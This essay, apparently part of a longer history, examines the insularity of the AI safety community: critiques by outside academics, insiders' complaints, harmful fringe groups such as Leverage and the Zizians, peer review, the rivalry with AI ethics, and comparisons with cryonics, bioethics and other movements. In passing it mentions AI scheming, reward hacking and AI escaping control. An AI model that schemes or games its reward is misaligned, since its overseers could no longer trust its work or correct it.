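Shazeda Ahmed mostly studied technology in China, but as a graduate student at Berkeley she kept meeting people who worried about AI and existential risk. They were a tight-knit group on the edge of academic life. In 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried was giving large sums to such causes through his FTX Future Fund, and Ahmed thought the money might make the group much more influential. She and four colleagues at Princeton first looked at who had received it. Some were computer science professors who used a grant to take a semester off teaching. Ahmed told Hendrix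 (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that these professors hadn't looked into the ideas behind the money.

The journal First Monday published the resulting paper in 2024. Ahmed and her colleagues describe AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group whose members share values and ways of producing knowledge. They open with an imaginary student who joins a campus club, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, follows the online forums and takes a job building language models. The student then realises that the community that influenced these choices is also shaping how governments and the press think about AI.

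The paper analyses four practices that sustain the community, beginning with forums and career advice, which bring people in. The careers site 80,000 Hours, which comes out of effective altruism, judges problems by how important, solvable and neglected they are, and lists jobs for people who want to work on them. Neglect matters because one more worker adds more to a field of ten people than to a field of ten thousand. In *Episode 101* of the philosophy podcast Overthink, Ahmed pointed out that AI safety is no longer neglected, which weakens this reason for joining. Forum members post research without peer review and quickly build on one another's posts.

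Forecasting makes the work feel urgent. A student who thinks human-level AI may be five years away has a reason to join the field now rather than after a doctorate. Ahmed wondered in 2024 what people who expected utopia or disaster within three to five years would say when that time was up. Those deadlines fall between 2027 and 2029, so her question is still open.

Research papers are supposed to turn this urgency into progress, but Ahmed complained that members define safety too loosely for anyone to measure it. She thought engineers could check the safety of some AI systems with a known use, as they can with an aircraft, but not the safety of AI in the abstract.

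Prize competitions attract people who might never apply for a job in the field. The organisers choose the questions and the winning answers. A newcomer could find a problem on a forum, win a prize for working on it, post the result on the same forum and then get a job through the careers site.

Much of this is true of any science. Physicists also have career advisers, conferences and prizes, and their students learn what counts as a good question from people already in the field. The four practices help explain how belief in AI risk spreads, but the belief could spread in the same way whether it was true or false. To make a stronger criticism, Ahmed would need to show that the community avoids outside checks.

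Ahmed's best evidence for this concerns disclosure. The psychologist Molly Crockett asked her whether people in AI safety declare their funding, as researchers with tobacco industry money do. Ahmed replied that the opposite was true, and that she and some colleagues had seen forum posts advising people to play down or omit a project's link with effective altruism. She didn't say how many such posts they had found, so it is hard to know whether this advice was common or came from only a few people.

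Ahmed, an open critic, thinks politicians lose time on speculative dangers that they could spend on present problems with testable solutions. But she described most of her interviewees as very earnest, and she saw value in some of their technical work, such as marking AI-written text so that readers can recognise it. The interviews belong to separate research. Princeton CITP, the university's centre for technology policy, announced a talk on how alignment researchers work, and in May 2025 UC Santa Cruz (2025) was still advertising "preliminary findings" from an interview study.

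The First Monday paper appeared in a special issue for work that had struggled to find a publisher, and the contributors reviewed one another's papers. Jacob Metcalf, one of the editors, said that earlier reviewers had found some of these papers too negative or too sweeping about people. He took this as pressure not to criticise computer scientists. He may be right, but some AI safety researchers similarly defend publishing on LessWrong by saying that established reviewers wouldn't give their ideas a fair hearing.

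LessWrong's users had little to say about the paper. When somebody posted the abstract and introduction there, one member found them hard to read and couldn't work out the main point. The poster explained that it wasn't their paper. LessWrong's members responded more fully to the charge of insularity when people on their own side made it.

### Complaints from inside

For *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), McLean interviewed 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024 and asked whether their community had made any big mistakes. McLean looked for senior people with varied opinions and backgrounds, but chose them partly because they were easy to reach. The research organisation FAR.AI published the results. Its founder, Adam Gleave, was one of the interviewees and commented on a draft.

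| Perceived mistake | Interviewees who named it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Relying too much on theoretical arguments | 9 |
| Communicating badly with the wider world | 6 |
| Pushing extreme or odd views | 4 |
| Thinking too little for themselves | 4 |
| Being too close to the leading AI companies | 3 |
| Underestimating the public and government policy | 3 |

The nine thought that the case for AI risk relied too heavily on certain kinds of theoretical argument. Some interviewees also criticised theoretical research. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, for example, doubted that several highly mathematical research programmes would make AI safer. Evan Hubinger defended MIRI, saying that it had no capable general-purpose models to experiment on when it chose its approach. A LessWrong member replied that some experiments could have been done years earlier. For example, the member thought somebody could have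 done FAR.AI's work on attacking strong Go-playing programs soon after one became freely available in 2017.

The six people who wanted better communication disagreed about what needed to change. Some thought the community came across as too extreme, and others thought it was too conciliatory. Some interviewees regretted that the field had neglected the public and politicians for so long, while others counted the campaign for a pause in AI development among its mistakes. The count of six is evidence that insiders were unhappy with how the field presented itself, but not of whether they would have preferred more essays like Yudkowsky's in TIME or none.

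One LessWrong member thought that trying to sound normal had already done damage. In this member's view, some speakers talked to policymakers about AI-designed bioweapons because the topic sounded more respectable than AI escaping human control, even if they considered bioweapons less likely, and policymakers then planned for the wrong danger. McLean also reported a complaint that jargon puts newcomers off and gives "culty vibes". The examples were "p(doom)" (someone's estimate of the chance of catastrophe), "x-risk", and the initials of Yudkowsky's Harry Potter novel. A LessWrong member defended "x-risk" as a useful concept and said nobody knows how to make it sound less weird.

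The most serious accusation came from Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause. She suspected that the rationalists had deliberately kept to themselves so that they could work only with people who shared their views and avoid people they thought weren't clever enough. A LessWrong member replied that this hadn't been their experience. They saw the insularity as a kind of trauma response after the scientific establishment had ignored the field from 2003 to 2023. The two explanations could both be true, because a group that universities ignore has to recruit among its friends, and after twenty years it may have come to prefer working with them.

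McLean's numbers are minimums because they come from answers to an open question. Nine of the 17 interviewees (53%) brought up the reliance on theory, but the other eight may have shared the concern and not thought to mention it. Asking everyone to rate each item on the finished list would have shown how many agreed. McLean also couldn't get an interview with anyone from MIRI, although many of the interviewees criticised it.

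Every interviewee was at least somewhat persuaded that AI could cause an existential catastrophe, so when they said that odd views or jargon put people off, they were mostly guessing about other people. They disagreed with each other more than McLean had expected. Seven accepted to some degree the usual story, in which an AI with the wrong goals takes control, and two explicitly rejected it. This is only weak evidence against the charge of groupthink, because McLean had sought out people who disagreed.

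### Small groups that went wrong

People who defer to a respected researcher usually end up with a few poorly reasoned opinions at worst, but deference did far more harm in a few small groups on the edge of the rationalist community. Brennan counts perhaps half a dozen groups with very strange beliefs, some of them apparently harmless, and writes mainly about three.

Leverage Research tried to develop a complete theory of psychology. Its researchers drew diagrams of their own beliefs and goals, and questioned one another for hours to find hidden ones. They began using "demons" as a metaphor for moods and habits that pass unnoticed between people, and some eventually came to believe that the occult was real. Interviewees said nobody in particular was to blame. One trainer who broke people down in six-hour sessions couldn't sleep because of panic attacks that her own sessions had caused.

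Black Lotus was a camp at the Burning Man festival. Brennan describes its leader as an alleged rapist who taught his followers that everyone acts from hidden selfish motives. One interviewee considered this teaching the group's worst harm because they took a long time to trust anyone afterwards.

The Zizians are a loose group of vegan anarchists whom Brennan, in an August 2025 article, connects with six violent deaths. Brennan writes that a man "allegedly" murdered the main witness in a case against several members, but describes a stabbing and a shoot-out with police as acts of the group. This is Brennan's account, and only the courts can decide who is guilty of what.

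The evidence about the Zizians is also the thinnest. The group has no former members to interview, and Brennan calls any claim about its inner workings speculative. Yet Brennan also writes that the interviews leave no doubt about the motive, an obscure version of decision theory in which people should always escalate when threatened. Brennan had good access to the other groups, partly through friendship. The interviewees included former partners, former clients and the father of a friend of Brennan's child. People will tell a friend things they wouldn't tell a reporter, but a friend may find it harder to write something that hurts them.

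Academics who study coercive groups often treat beliefs as secondary and look for threats, sleep deprivation and isolation. Most of Brennan's interviewees insisted that the beliefs mattered most. Their best example is the man accused of killing the witness, who seems to have had little contact with the Zizians' leader beyond reading her blog. But rationalists may tend to favour explanations based on ideas, and many people have read about decision theory without hurting anyone.

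Brennan blames two traits that rationalists admire: "taking ideas seriously", which means acting on all the implications of a belief, and "agency", which means pursuing goals even if this involves breaking rules. Both can work well when the belief is correct, and Brennan credits them with the community's early warnings about COVID-19 and AI. They become dangerous when someone adopts a strange belief on another person's authority and acts on it as thoroughly as if they had checked it. Several interviewees also blamed consequentialism, the view that only an action's results make it right or wrong. If the fate of humanity is at stake, this view can seem to justify almost any harm to the people involved. The leader of Black Lotus convinced some followers that he would achieve extraordinary things once he recovered from depression, and that helping him was therefore worth any amount of their time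 and money.

Many of the people who joined these groups already had a mental illness, no job, or nowhere affordable to live. A disproportionate number were transgender, and their families had often rejected them. They had read that AI might soon kill everyone and that a few exceptional people could prevent it, but then couldn't get a job in AI safety. They found it hard to turn down a small group that offered both a home and a part in saving the world, and even harder to leave one.

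According to Brennan, regular contact with something outside the group protected people. Residents of Benton House, the early group house, also thought they were helping to save the world. Mike Blume arrived there depressed and unemployed, learned to program, and now works as a programmer and donates to AI safety and global health charities. CFAR taught psychological techniques too, but it mostly tested them on outside volunteers for about an hour at a time and dropped the ones that didn't seem to help. Even within Leverage, a team developing a cryptocurrency stayed fairly normal, while the teams that spent all day analysing one another did not. The comparison is useful because the teams shared an employer and many of its ideas. It doesn't quite prove that practical work protects people, since the more stable researchers may have preferred practical projects.

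The norm of open criticism seems to have protected people much less. LessWrong's members could vote down a bad post or criticize its argument, but they couldn't do this to a private conversation. Leverage's teams kept their research secret even from one another. Its researchers lived together, dated one another, and relied on their employer for meals, transport and help in a crisis. Outsiders' disapproval made things worse, because members of Leverage got tired of defending it at parties, went to fewer of them, and lost touch with people who might have noticed that something was wrong.

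In 2010, LessWrong's users applied published cult checklists to their own site, a public website with thousands of readers, most of whom never met. On Brennan's evidence, the danger was in households and workplaces of a few dozen people or fewer, and a website could pass every item on a checklist while such a group formed among its readers. A checklist that looks for control by a leader would also have missed much of what happened at Leverage, where the pressure came from colleagues. Yudkowsky's essays on cults had at least warned readers to judge a group by its behaviour rather than its label.

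Brennan suggests keeping work, housing and therapy separate, having several friends who aren't rationalists, and distrusting any long chain of reasoning that ends in permission to hurt someone. Brennan also recommends "ethical injunctions", rules that a person keeps even when there is a very good argument for breaking them. The idea has been in the community since at least 2008, when Yudkowsky wrote an essay about it, but it is in tension with taking ideas seriously.

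One interviewee thought that rationalists are no more dysfunctional than other people and attract attention only because their justifications are so unusual. Testing this would require counting abusive groups in communities of a similar size and age, which Brennan didn't attempt. The article is better evidence about how these groups went wrong than about how likely a newcomer is to end up in one.

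### Research outside the universities

AI safety researchers are much less isolated than this, but they too have often worked, lived and socialised with people who already agree with them. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, says that until recently most academics thought of the field as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of language models at Harvard, compares academics' suspicion of the field to how people feel when someone tries to recruit them to a religion.

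The article discloses that Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, which has given more than $205 million to projects on advanced AI since January 2024. It criticises the field for depending on a small circle of donors, including Coefficient Giving. That is a good sign of the article's independence, though the funding is still relevant when judging its claims.

In 2023 Krueger wrote on LessWrong about why safety researchers outside universities didn't publish at the usual machine-learning conferences. According to Transformer, they gave him three kinds of answer: everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, they didn't know how to write that sort of paper, or they were too busy and nobody wanted to do it. These sound like answers from people who had never needed academics' approval, because their donors and employers didn't ask for it. None of the answers was that academics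 had rejected their work.

The habit caused problems that the researchers might not notice. Saphra's colleagues in language research complained that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what calculations a neural network performs, kept rediscovering existing methods. Another group of researchers warned that safety researchers who look for scheming by AI might over-interpret what they see, as scientists who taught apes sign language once did. A LessWrong member who responded to McLean's study admitted to not really understanding how research worked before attending a major machine-learning conference. The same person thought journals had wrongly rejected some good ideas, but that writing for them usually improves the science.

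Peer review has problems of its own. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier of AI is "like three years in the rest of the world". Some reviewers hand the work to ChatGPT. AI-safety researchers, like most in machine learning, now post their papers online before anyone has reviewed them, but AI safety differs in who checks them afterwards. To join the Alignment Forum, the more selective sister site of LessWrong, a researcher has to earn the trust of existing members, and working on alignment professionally isn't enough. Hiring can work the same way. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was recruiting for a new team, said it was much easier to take someone he already knew than to vet a stranger from the internet.

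Insiders can also face pressure not to criticize the field. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who both worked on existential risk, published a paper in 2021 that accused their field of lacking a rigorous method. They reported losing friends, collaborators and mentors in arguments over whether they should publish it, and whether funders in effective altruism would stop supporting them and their institutions. This is two people's account of one paper, but the pressure they describe wouldn't show up in public discussion, because researchers who give in to it don't publish their criticism.

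Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, tried to measure how often anyone checks the field's results. In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, Navaie found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external test of its main claim. When a researcher finds no cases among *n* papers, a standard formula (Wilson's) gives the upper end of the 95% confidence interval as

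1.96² ÷ (*n* + 1.96²) = 3.84 ÷ 13.84 ≈ 27.8%

so the true share could be anything from zero to more than a quarter. Navaie concludes that independent checking can't be common. The measure is harsh, however, because a paper with a new result can hardly cite a replication that nobody has yet had time to do. Searching for later papers that tested the same claims would be fairer. Navaie also did all the coding alone and didn't apply it to ordinary machine-learning papers, so the pilot can't show that alignment research is worse. On another measure the papers did well, since nine of the ten discussed their own limitations in some substance.

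The field's credibility may depend less on whether peer review works than on whether outsiders think it does. Transformer cites a Pew survey in which a large majority of Americans were confident that scientists act in the public interest. Researchers who publish mainly on a rationalist forum can't count on that trust. A Transformer reader added that people in the field had talked among themselves for so long that they never developed a way to explain their work to outsiders.

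Universities have since become much more interested in AI safety. Saphra calls it a "super, super hot topic" among students, and applications to MATS rose about twentyfold in three years. But academics have less computing power than AI companies and often can't access the internals of the companies' models. So some researchers who would once have avoided universities because academics laughed at them now avoid universities for practical reasons.

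### The quarrel with AI ethics

Before 2022, most academics who took the social effects of AI seriously worked in AI ethics rather than AI safety. They study harms that AI systems already cause, such as hiring software that favours white men from elite universities, or face recognition that leads police to arrest the wrong person. They might have been natural allies for AI safety, but they have also competed with it for grants, press coverage and politicians' time.

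Sociologists use the term boundary work for how members of an established field mark a rival or newcomer as outside it. The contributors to the First Monday issue did some of this in their interview with Hendrix. Émile Torres, who spent ten years in the movement before turning against it, groups transhumanism, rationalism, effective altruism and several related ideas under the acronym TESCREAL. Torres called their vision of the future a kind of tyranny. Metcalf thought the vision was too wrong to be worth refuting. A safety researcher who heard this would have little reason to read the rest of the issue, including Ahmed's more measured paper.

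Safety researchers have been dismissive too. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) give the example of people who dismiss ethics research as non-technical or irrelevant to humanity's long-term future. Some of McLean's interviewees thought their colleagues had been too quick to do this. A LessWrong member who had once agreed was no longer sure, having heard that ethicists were uncooperative when alignment researchers approached them. But the member also wondered whether alignment researchers were just bad at politics. Another member attributed the dismissiveness mostly to a feeling of looking down on people.

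Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh distinguish four ways the two fields can deal with each other. They can try to discredit each other, refuse to discuss their differences, share conferences while talking past each other, or state their disagreements clearly and cooperate where they can. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh favour the last, which they call "critical bridging". They didn't measure how common each is.

They did measure how far the two fields study the same problems. They used software to group the titles and abstracts of 1,770 ethics papers and 1,780 safety papers by topic, then compared the risks and remedies themselves. Ethics papers dealt more with injustice and existing harms, and safety papers more with risks that future capabilities might bring. But both fields were concerned about transparency, whether other researchers can reproduce results, and weak rules for governing AI.

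Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh couldn't collect the ethics and safety papers in the same way. The ethics papers are everything from two conferences since 2018. AI safety had no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so the safety papers came from an earlier review and from a list of 35 organisations, plus some individual researchers. They also left out blog posts, which rarely have usable records, and so missed most of what appears on LessWrong. Their safety papers are probably closer to mainstream academic work than the field as a whole is. Abstracts can also overlap because they use the same word for different things. "Transparency" may mean that a company publishes what data it used, or that researchers can see what happens inside a neural network.

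Some of the common ground between AI safety and AI ethics dates from the academic turn. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) credits *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) with turning Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's concerns into five technical problems. One is reward hacking, in which a system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted. A researcher can work on this without believing that AI will cause human extinction or knowing about LessWrong. A standard example in AI ethics has a similar fault: hiring software that learns to match an employer's past decisions, including the prejudiced ones.

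## Comparisons with other movements

AI safety can be compared with other young fields that had to choose between publicity and technical work, or between a few rich donors and many small ones. These comparisons are useful because nobody can directly test whether more academics would have joined AI safety if Yudkowsky had been more modest. Muehlhauser (2017) examined eight such fields in *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*. He had left MIRI two years earlier for Open Philanthropy, which had begun to fund AI safety and expected to apply the lessons there first.

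He chose the eight fields partly because they resembled AI safety as it stood in mid-2016, and partly because good histories of them existed. He read or skimmed more than fifty books for the whole project. He studied bioethics fairly thoroughly, but wanted to spend less than ten hours on the conservative legal movement, and he warned that his impressions of the other seven fields were even more likely to be wrong than those of bioethics. His main, rather dull finding was that earlier funders had tried most of the obvious ways to build a field, such as paying for conferences, fellowships and professorships, and that these often worked. Cryonics and molecular nanotechnology are more interesting cases because they hardly grew.

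### Two fields that stayed small

Cryonics is the practice of preserving people at very low temperatures after doctors can no longer save them, in the hope that future doctors can revive them. It began in the 1960s, and half a century later companies had preserved only about 250 people. Molecular nanotechnology is Eric Drexler's proposal for tiny machines that would bond atoms together precisely enough to build almost anything the laws of nature allow. Its supporters have promoted it since the mid-1980s without attracting much money or scientific interest. President George W. Bush signed a national nanotechnology programme into law in 2003, but the programme's organisers largely left Drexler out and favoured more feasible work in chemistry and materials science.

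Muehlhauser noticed that the advocates of both ideas had written for the public before doing much technical work, and had received a lot of press. This annoyed scientists in the neighboring fields, cryobiology in one case and chemistry in the other. Many of them thought an idea with no compelling evidence was getting more attention than their own research, and some wrongly suspected it was getting a lot of money too. The advocates were also openly dismissive of these scientists, even though cryobiology and chemistry were the natural places to look for recruits and research funds.

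The scientists responded with boundary work. According to a history by the cryonicist Mike Darwin, cryobiologists called cryonicists frauds until the cryonicists threatened to sue. The cryobiologists also changed their professional societies' rules to keep cryonicists out, and asked members with links to cryonics to resign. They threatened to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage vessels, so the cryonicists had to build their own. They also urged California's funeral board to investigate cryonicists and shut them down. Muehlhauser warned that Darwin might be biased.

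The Singularity Institute made both choices too. It had a popular blog, an annual Summit and a Harry Potter novel before it had many technical papers, and Yudkowsky could be scathing about ordinary AI researchers. Some academics reacted much as the chemists had. Transformer quotes David Krueger, the AI professor at Montreal, as writing that certain claims on LessWrong led established researchers to place its members at "the peak of 'mount stupid'", a joking term for the point where people know just enough to be very confident. But there is no sign that computer scientists rewrote their societies' rules or threatened anyone's suppliers. Much of the separation was voluntary, since many safety researchers never submitted their work to the usual conferences.

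These two fields are close comparisons partly because they share AI safety's origins. The Extropians discussed nanotechnology and life extension on the same mailing list as superhuman AI, and nanotechnology was the first thing Yudkowsky expected to kill everyone. A chemist who had already dismissed Drexler might have dismissed Yudkowsky because of his associates. That makes it hard to count AI safety's early troubles as an independent third example of the pattern.

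A simpler explanation for why cryonics and nanotechnology stayed small is that the ideas may not work. Muehlhauser accepted that doubts about feasibility might explain all of their slow growth, and he stressed that he was very uncertain whether the publicity, the disparagement or the boundary work had made much difference. Scientists' hostility could also result from these doubts. Scientists who are sure that an idea is impossible will object to its publicity and keep its advocates out of their societies, and they would probably stay away from it even if its advocates were charming.

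AI safety's later history gives the simpler explanation some support. Academics became interested in AI safety as AI systems improved enormously, whereas nobody has revived a frozen person or built one of Drexler's assemblers. If early rudeness did lasting harm on its own, the field should have found it harder to recover. But it also had better advocates by then, so this comparison can't fully separate the effects of feasibility and manners either.

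### How bioethicists took over medical ethics

Bioethicists also annoyed a neighbouring profession, medicine, but they established themselves as experts. Until the 1960s, Americans assumed that doctors were the authorities on medical ethics. Then heart transplants raised new ethical questions. Older questions also came up after scandals such as the Tuskegee experiment, in which researchers left black men with syphilis untreated. Most doctors saw the subject as a distraction from treating patients, but theologians and philosophers began to work on it full-time. By the time government commissions and courts needed experts in the 1970s and 1980s, these scholars were the obvious people to ask.

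Muehlhauser relies here on a history by Robert Baker, who argues that American doctors had left a gap. From 1903 until the 1970s, the American Medical Association let each doctor interpret its ethical principles, so it had no official position to offer when judges and politicians wanted one. Baker contrasts this with Europe, where the new treatments and dilemmas were the same but medical societies had kept their authority. The Royal Dutch Medical Association settled the rules on euthanasia with the legal authorities, and no bioethicist had a part in any major decision. This comparison is better evidence than most of the report contains, because doctors behaved differently with the same technology, although courts, insurance and politics also differed.

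Bioethicists took over the teaching of medical ethics very quickly. In a 1972 survey of 102 American medical schools, none of the 94 that replied required a course in the subject. By 1984, 84% required one in the first two years of study. Doctors had not written textbooks because there had been no market for them, so lecturers used *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* by the bioethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress. Generations of medical students therefore learned to think in terms of the bioethicists' four principles (autonomy, justice, avoiding harm and doing good). Hospitals adopted ethics committees even faster. A survey published in 1983 found them in 4.3% of larger hospitals, and two years later, after a presidential commission had encouraged hospitals to set them up, the figure was 60%.

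It was also cheap. The Rockefeller Foundation helped start the Hastings Center, the first major bioethics institute. The Kennedy Foundation paid for a second institute, at Georgetown University, in 1971, and it had 20 full-time scholars within three years. Muehlhauser estimated that early funders gave $10–20 million in total between the late 1960s and the end of the 1970s. If those are dollars of the time, they would be worth very roughly seven times as much now, or up to $140 million. Coefficient Giving has spent more than that on advanced AI since January 2024. Muehlhauser concluded that the early bioethics funders did the obvious things and "got lucky" in how much came of them. He thought the field would have grown much more slowly without their money, but he couldn't be sure.

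AI safety had a similar gap to fill. Before 2014 very few computer scientists studied whether people could control a machine more intelligent than themselves, so for a decade the Singularity Institute was almost alone in working on the question. But it didn't become the body that governments turned to. One reason may be that the founders of bioethics, though Baker calls them "an oddball collection", were mostly established scholars who worked at universities and well-funded institutes. Another may be timing, since there was no superhuman machine to regulate in 2006, whereas judges were already hearing patients' cases in 1976. By the time politicians wanted advice about AI, they could also get it from companies, professors and AI ethics researchers.

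### Patient investment in ideas

Twenty-six scholars and writers met in 1938 to discuss how to revive free-market economics when most governments were moving towards central planning. By 1980 their ideas, which historians call neoliberalism, dominated economic policy in the United States and Britain. The economist Friedrich Hayek, who founded the Mont Pèlerin Society to continue the discussions after the war, persuaded the movement's donors to support academics, journalists and think tanks for decades rather than try to win the next election. When high inflation and unemployment discredited the prevailing policies in the 1970s, his allies had an alternative ready.

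Hayek also received popular publicity when *Reader's Digest* published a shortened version of his book *The Road to Serfdom* in 1945, a year after the original. The publicity didn't ruin his movement's standing, though he was already a professor who had done technical work.

Muehlhauser thought this familiar story left out luck and, above all, money. Lower taxes and less regulation benefit large companies and their owners, who could afford to promote the ideas and did so aggressively from the 1970s. A movement whose proposals don't enrich anyone powerful might follow Hayek's plan exactly and still fail.

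AI safety is an odd case by this standard because its early donors, though rich, didn't stand to profit from a slower arrival of superhuman AI. AI companies now employ many safety researchers because a model that follows instructions is easier to sell. They have much less commercial interest in safety work that would stop them from building something. Hayek's example therefore suggests that work on making AI models reliable would get funding and work toward a ban would get very little, which is roughly what has happened.

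The conservative legal movement began badly despite having wealthy backers. Muehlhauser's account draws on a 2008 book by the political scientist Steven Teles, which he considered perhaps the best of the histories he had read. In the 1970s, conservative donors paid for law firms in different regions of the country. The firms mostly reacted to what liberals did, and they depended on local businessmen, who dropped their free-market principles whenever state intervention suited them.

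In 1980 Michael Horowitz wrote a report for the Scaife Foundation, one of these donors, that criticised almost everything the movement had built. He thought the movement had a poor moral reputation, particularly among young lawyers, who associated caring about justice with the left. He wanted it to rely less on business, compete for students at universities, and stop counting easy but useless achievements such as briefs filed in court. Donors circulated the report, and by the 1990s they had moved their money to organisations that worked as he recommended. One was the Federalist Society, which conservative law students had started in the early 1980s. Its frequent debates gradually made it less embarrassing to be a conservative at a law school.

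Karnofsky's 2012 review of the Singularity Institute also told donors publicly that an organisation they liked was going about things the wrong way. What followed fits fairly well with Teles's finding that old organisations seldom changed much and new ones did most of the successful work. Muehlhauser improved the Institute, but the conference in Puerto Rico and the research centre at Berkeley did more to bring in academics. Teles also thought that conservatives had succeeded more by changing their ideas, after decades of argument about how judges should read the constitution, than by selling them better. AI safety researchers did something similar when they turned broad fears about superintelligence into problems that a graduate student could work on.

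The movement's most successful branch, law and economics, fits poorly with the explanation of why cryonics failed. Its members analysed legal rules with economic theory. Douglas Baird, later dean of the University of Chicago Law School, recalled that people like Richard Posner would study family law for six weeks and then explain why everybody in the field was "100 percent wrong". The specialists would reply that they were only 80% wrong. Yudkowsky's academic critics likewise complained about outsiders who reason everything out from scratch and then lecture the experts. Yet Teles considers law and economics the most successful intellectual movement in American law in thirty years.

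Posner could disparage traditional legal scholarship without stunting his own field partly because he was a law professor himself and published in law reviews, where specialists could check his arguments and found many of them useful. The law-and-economics movement also worked to win people over. Henry Manne, another law professor, ran economics seminars for judges, and by 1990 about 40% of federal judges had attended one. So disparaging neighbouring fields doesn't always stunt a new one, though it may do the most damage when the newcomers have little to show the specialists they criticize.

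American geriatrics most resembles AI safety in its funding, since both have depended heavily on one foundation. From the early 1980s the John A. Hartford Foundation put nearly all its effort into medicine for the elderly, and by 2012 it had made 560 grants worth $451 million. It paid for research centres and the training of doctors, nurses and social workers, and it worked to get questions about old age into licensing exams, so that colleges had to teach the subject. Some of the projects disappointed, but overall the plan worked. The foundation had an advantage over funders of AI safety because nobody doubted that its subject was real.

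### Movements with many small donors

American environmentalists had foundation money too, mostly to start new organisations, but ordinary members soon became more important. The Sierra Club grew from 16,500 members in 1960 to 246,000 in 1985. In Gallup's polls, the share of people who thought the government should give more attention to cleaner air and water rose from 17% in 1965 to 53% in 1970. About 20 million people reportedly took part in the first Earth Day that April. Muehlhauser couldn't easily find the source of this figure, but pointed out that the event would have been huge even with a third as many people.

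No small group planned this, and some of the movement's best results were accidents. One example is a 1969 law that requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their major projects. Senator Henry Jackson came up with the bill with almost no involvement from environmental groups, and the vague clause about impact statements nearly didn't make the final version. Activists noticed only later that the clause let them sue agencies, and the courts happened to interpret it broadly. A historian who knew only that the movement was large and the law was strong would probably have credited the movement with the law.

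AI safety now has public concern but not a large membership. Most Americans see at least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity, but the field still gets most of its philanthropic money from one source. Environmentalists also had visible harms to point to, such as dirty rivers and smog. Still, their success suggests that a cause can win strong laws even when each person benefits only a little and no industry gains, which should encourage people who want to restrict AI.

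Animal advocates also depended mainly on members and small donors until recently. Their movement goes back to a society that the Reverend Arthur Broome founded in London in 1824, but its modern form owes a great deal to one book, Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* (1975). When an Open Philanthropy colleague of Muehlhauser asked roughly 40 leaders of the movement what had first influenced them, more than half mentioned the book. Yudkowsky's novel brought in about a quarter of LessWrong's survey respondents, so a single author can evidently have a large effect on who joins a movement. Both figures are limited because they leave out readers who disliked the books or did nothing after reading them.

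The animal movement also had embarrassing messengers. The Animal Liberation Front, which Ronnie Lee started in Britain in the 1970s, broke into laboratories and destroyed property. Other groups later persuaded fast-food chains to demand larger cages for hens, and in 2008 California voters banned the narrow crates that farmers used for pregnant pigs. The extremists didn't prevent these successes. They may have delayed them or made the moderates look reasonable by comparison, but this history can't show which.

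### What eight cases can support

The table compares these fields with AI safety. The last column is a judgement about how far the same conditions applied, and several answers changed over time.

| Field | What the founders did | Who paid | Outcome | Did the same hold for AI safety? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cryonics and molecular nanotechnology | Sought publicity before doing much technical work, and belittled neighbouring scientists | Mostly a few philanthropists | Both stayed small | Yes until about 2012, but AI then improved and academics joined |
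| Bioethics | Took up questions that American doctors had neglected | Foundations and a federal agency | Ethics courses in most medical schools, and influence on the law | Partly: the question was free, but governments had no urgent need of an answer |
| Free-market economics | Supported academics and writers for decades | Foundations, large companies and their owners | Dominated American and British policy by 1980 | Partly: donors were patient, but few of them stood to profit |
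| Conservative legal movement | Changed strategy after a harsh report | Foundations and companies | Strong in law schools and courts | Partly: criticism led to reforms, but new organisations did more |
| American geriatrics | Trained staff and changed licensing exams | Largely one foundation | Grew much faster than it otherwise would have | Yes for the funding, no for a problem that everyone accepted |
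| Environmentalism | Recruited a mass membership | Many small donors, with foundation money at the start | Major laws in the 1960s and 1970s | No: many people worry, but few belong |
| Animal advocacy | Published popular books, investigated farms and put pressure on companies | Members and small donors | Better conditions on some farms | Partly: a book brought in recruits, but large donors paid |

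Such a table has too few cases to show which choices helped the winners succeed. At least seven conditions in it might matter: early publicity, disparagement, a neglected question, donors who profit, a harsh self-review, a crisis at the right moment, and an idea that works. Seven yes-or-no conditions can combine in 2⁷ = 128 ways, and Muehlhauser had eight fields, so almost any explanation will fit some of the fields.

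He also knew how each field had turned out before he looked for the causes. A historian who knows that a field failed will notice its quarrels and see them as mistakes, but might call the same quarrels bold in a successful field. That could easily happen with law and economics.

A small calculation shows how little the two failures prove. Suppose that four in five fields with claims as strange as these stay small however their advocates behave. The chance that both cryonics and nanotechnology would stay small anyway is then

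0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64

Even if early publicity and disparagement guaranteed failure, so that the chance was 1, the evidence would favour this theory by 1 ÷ 0.64, or about 1.6 to 1. Someone who had given the theory a 30% chance should then raise that to about 40%. The increase should be smaller than this because the two fields shared many enthusiasts and critics, which makes them closer to one case than two.

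The choice of cases is another problem. Muehlhauser looked for fields that resembled AI safety, which makes the comparisons more relevant but leaves out dissimilar fields that made the same choices. He says that free-market economics came to his attention through early discussions of an article about what effective altruists could learn from it, so people in his own circle had already judged the movement a success worth copying. He also had a stake in his history of cryonics, which supports his decision as the Institute's director to cut back on publicity and push for academic papers. That doesn't make the history wrong, and he was careful to say how unsure he was.

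A better study would start with a list of every small field that was making bold claims in, say, 1985. One team would use only documents from before that date to record how each field dealt with the press and neighbouring fields. A second team would find out how large each field was thirty years later. This would take far longer than ten hours per field, and nobody seems to have done it.

### Szilárd and the Asilomar conference

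In 2015, MIRI published two studies by the researcher Katja Grace of scientists who had tried to prevent a disaster. The studies are more about warnings than about building a field, but the scientists had the credentials that Yudkowsky lacked, so the studies give some idea of what difference credentials can make.

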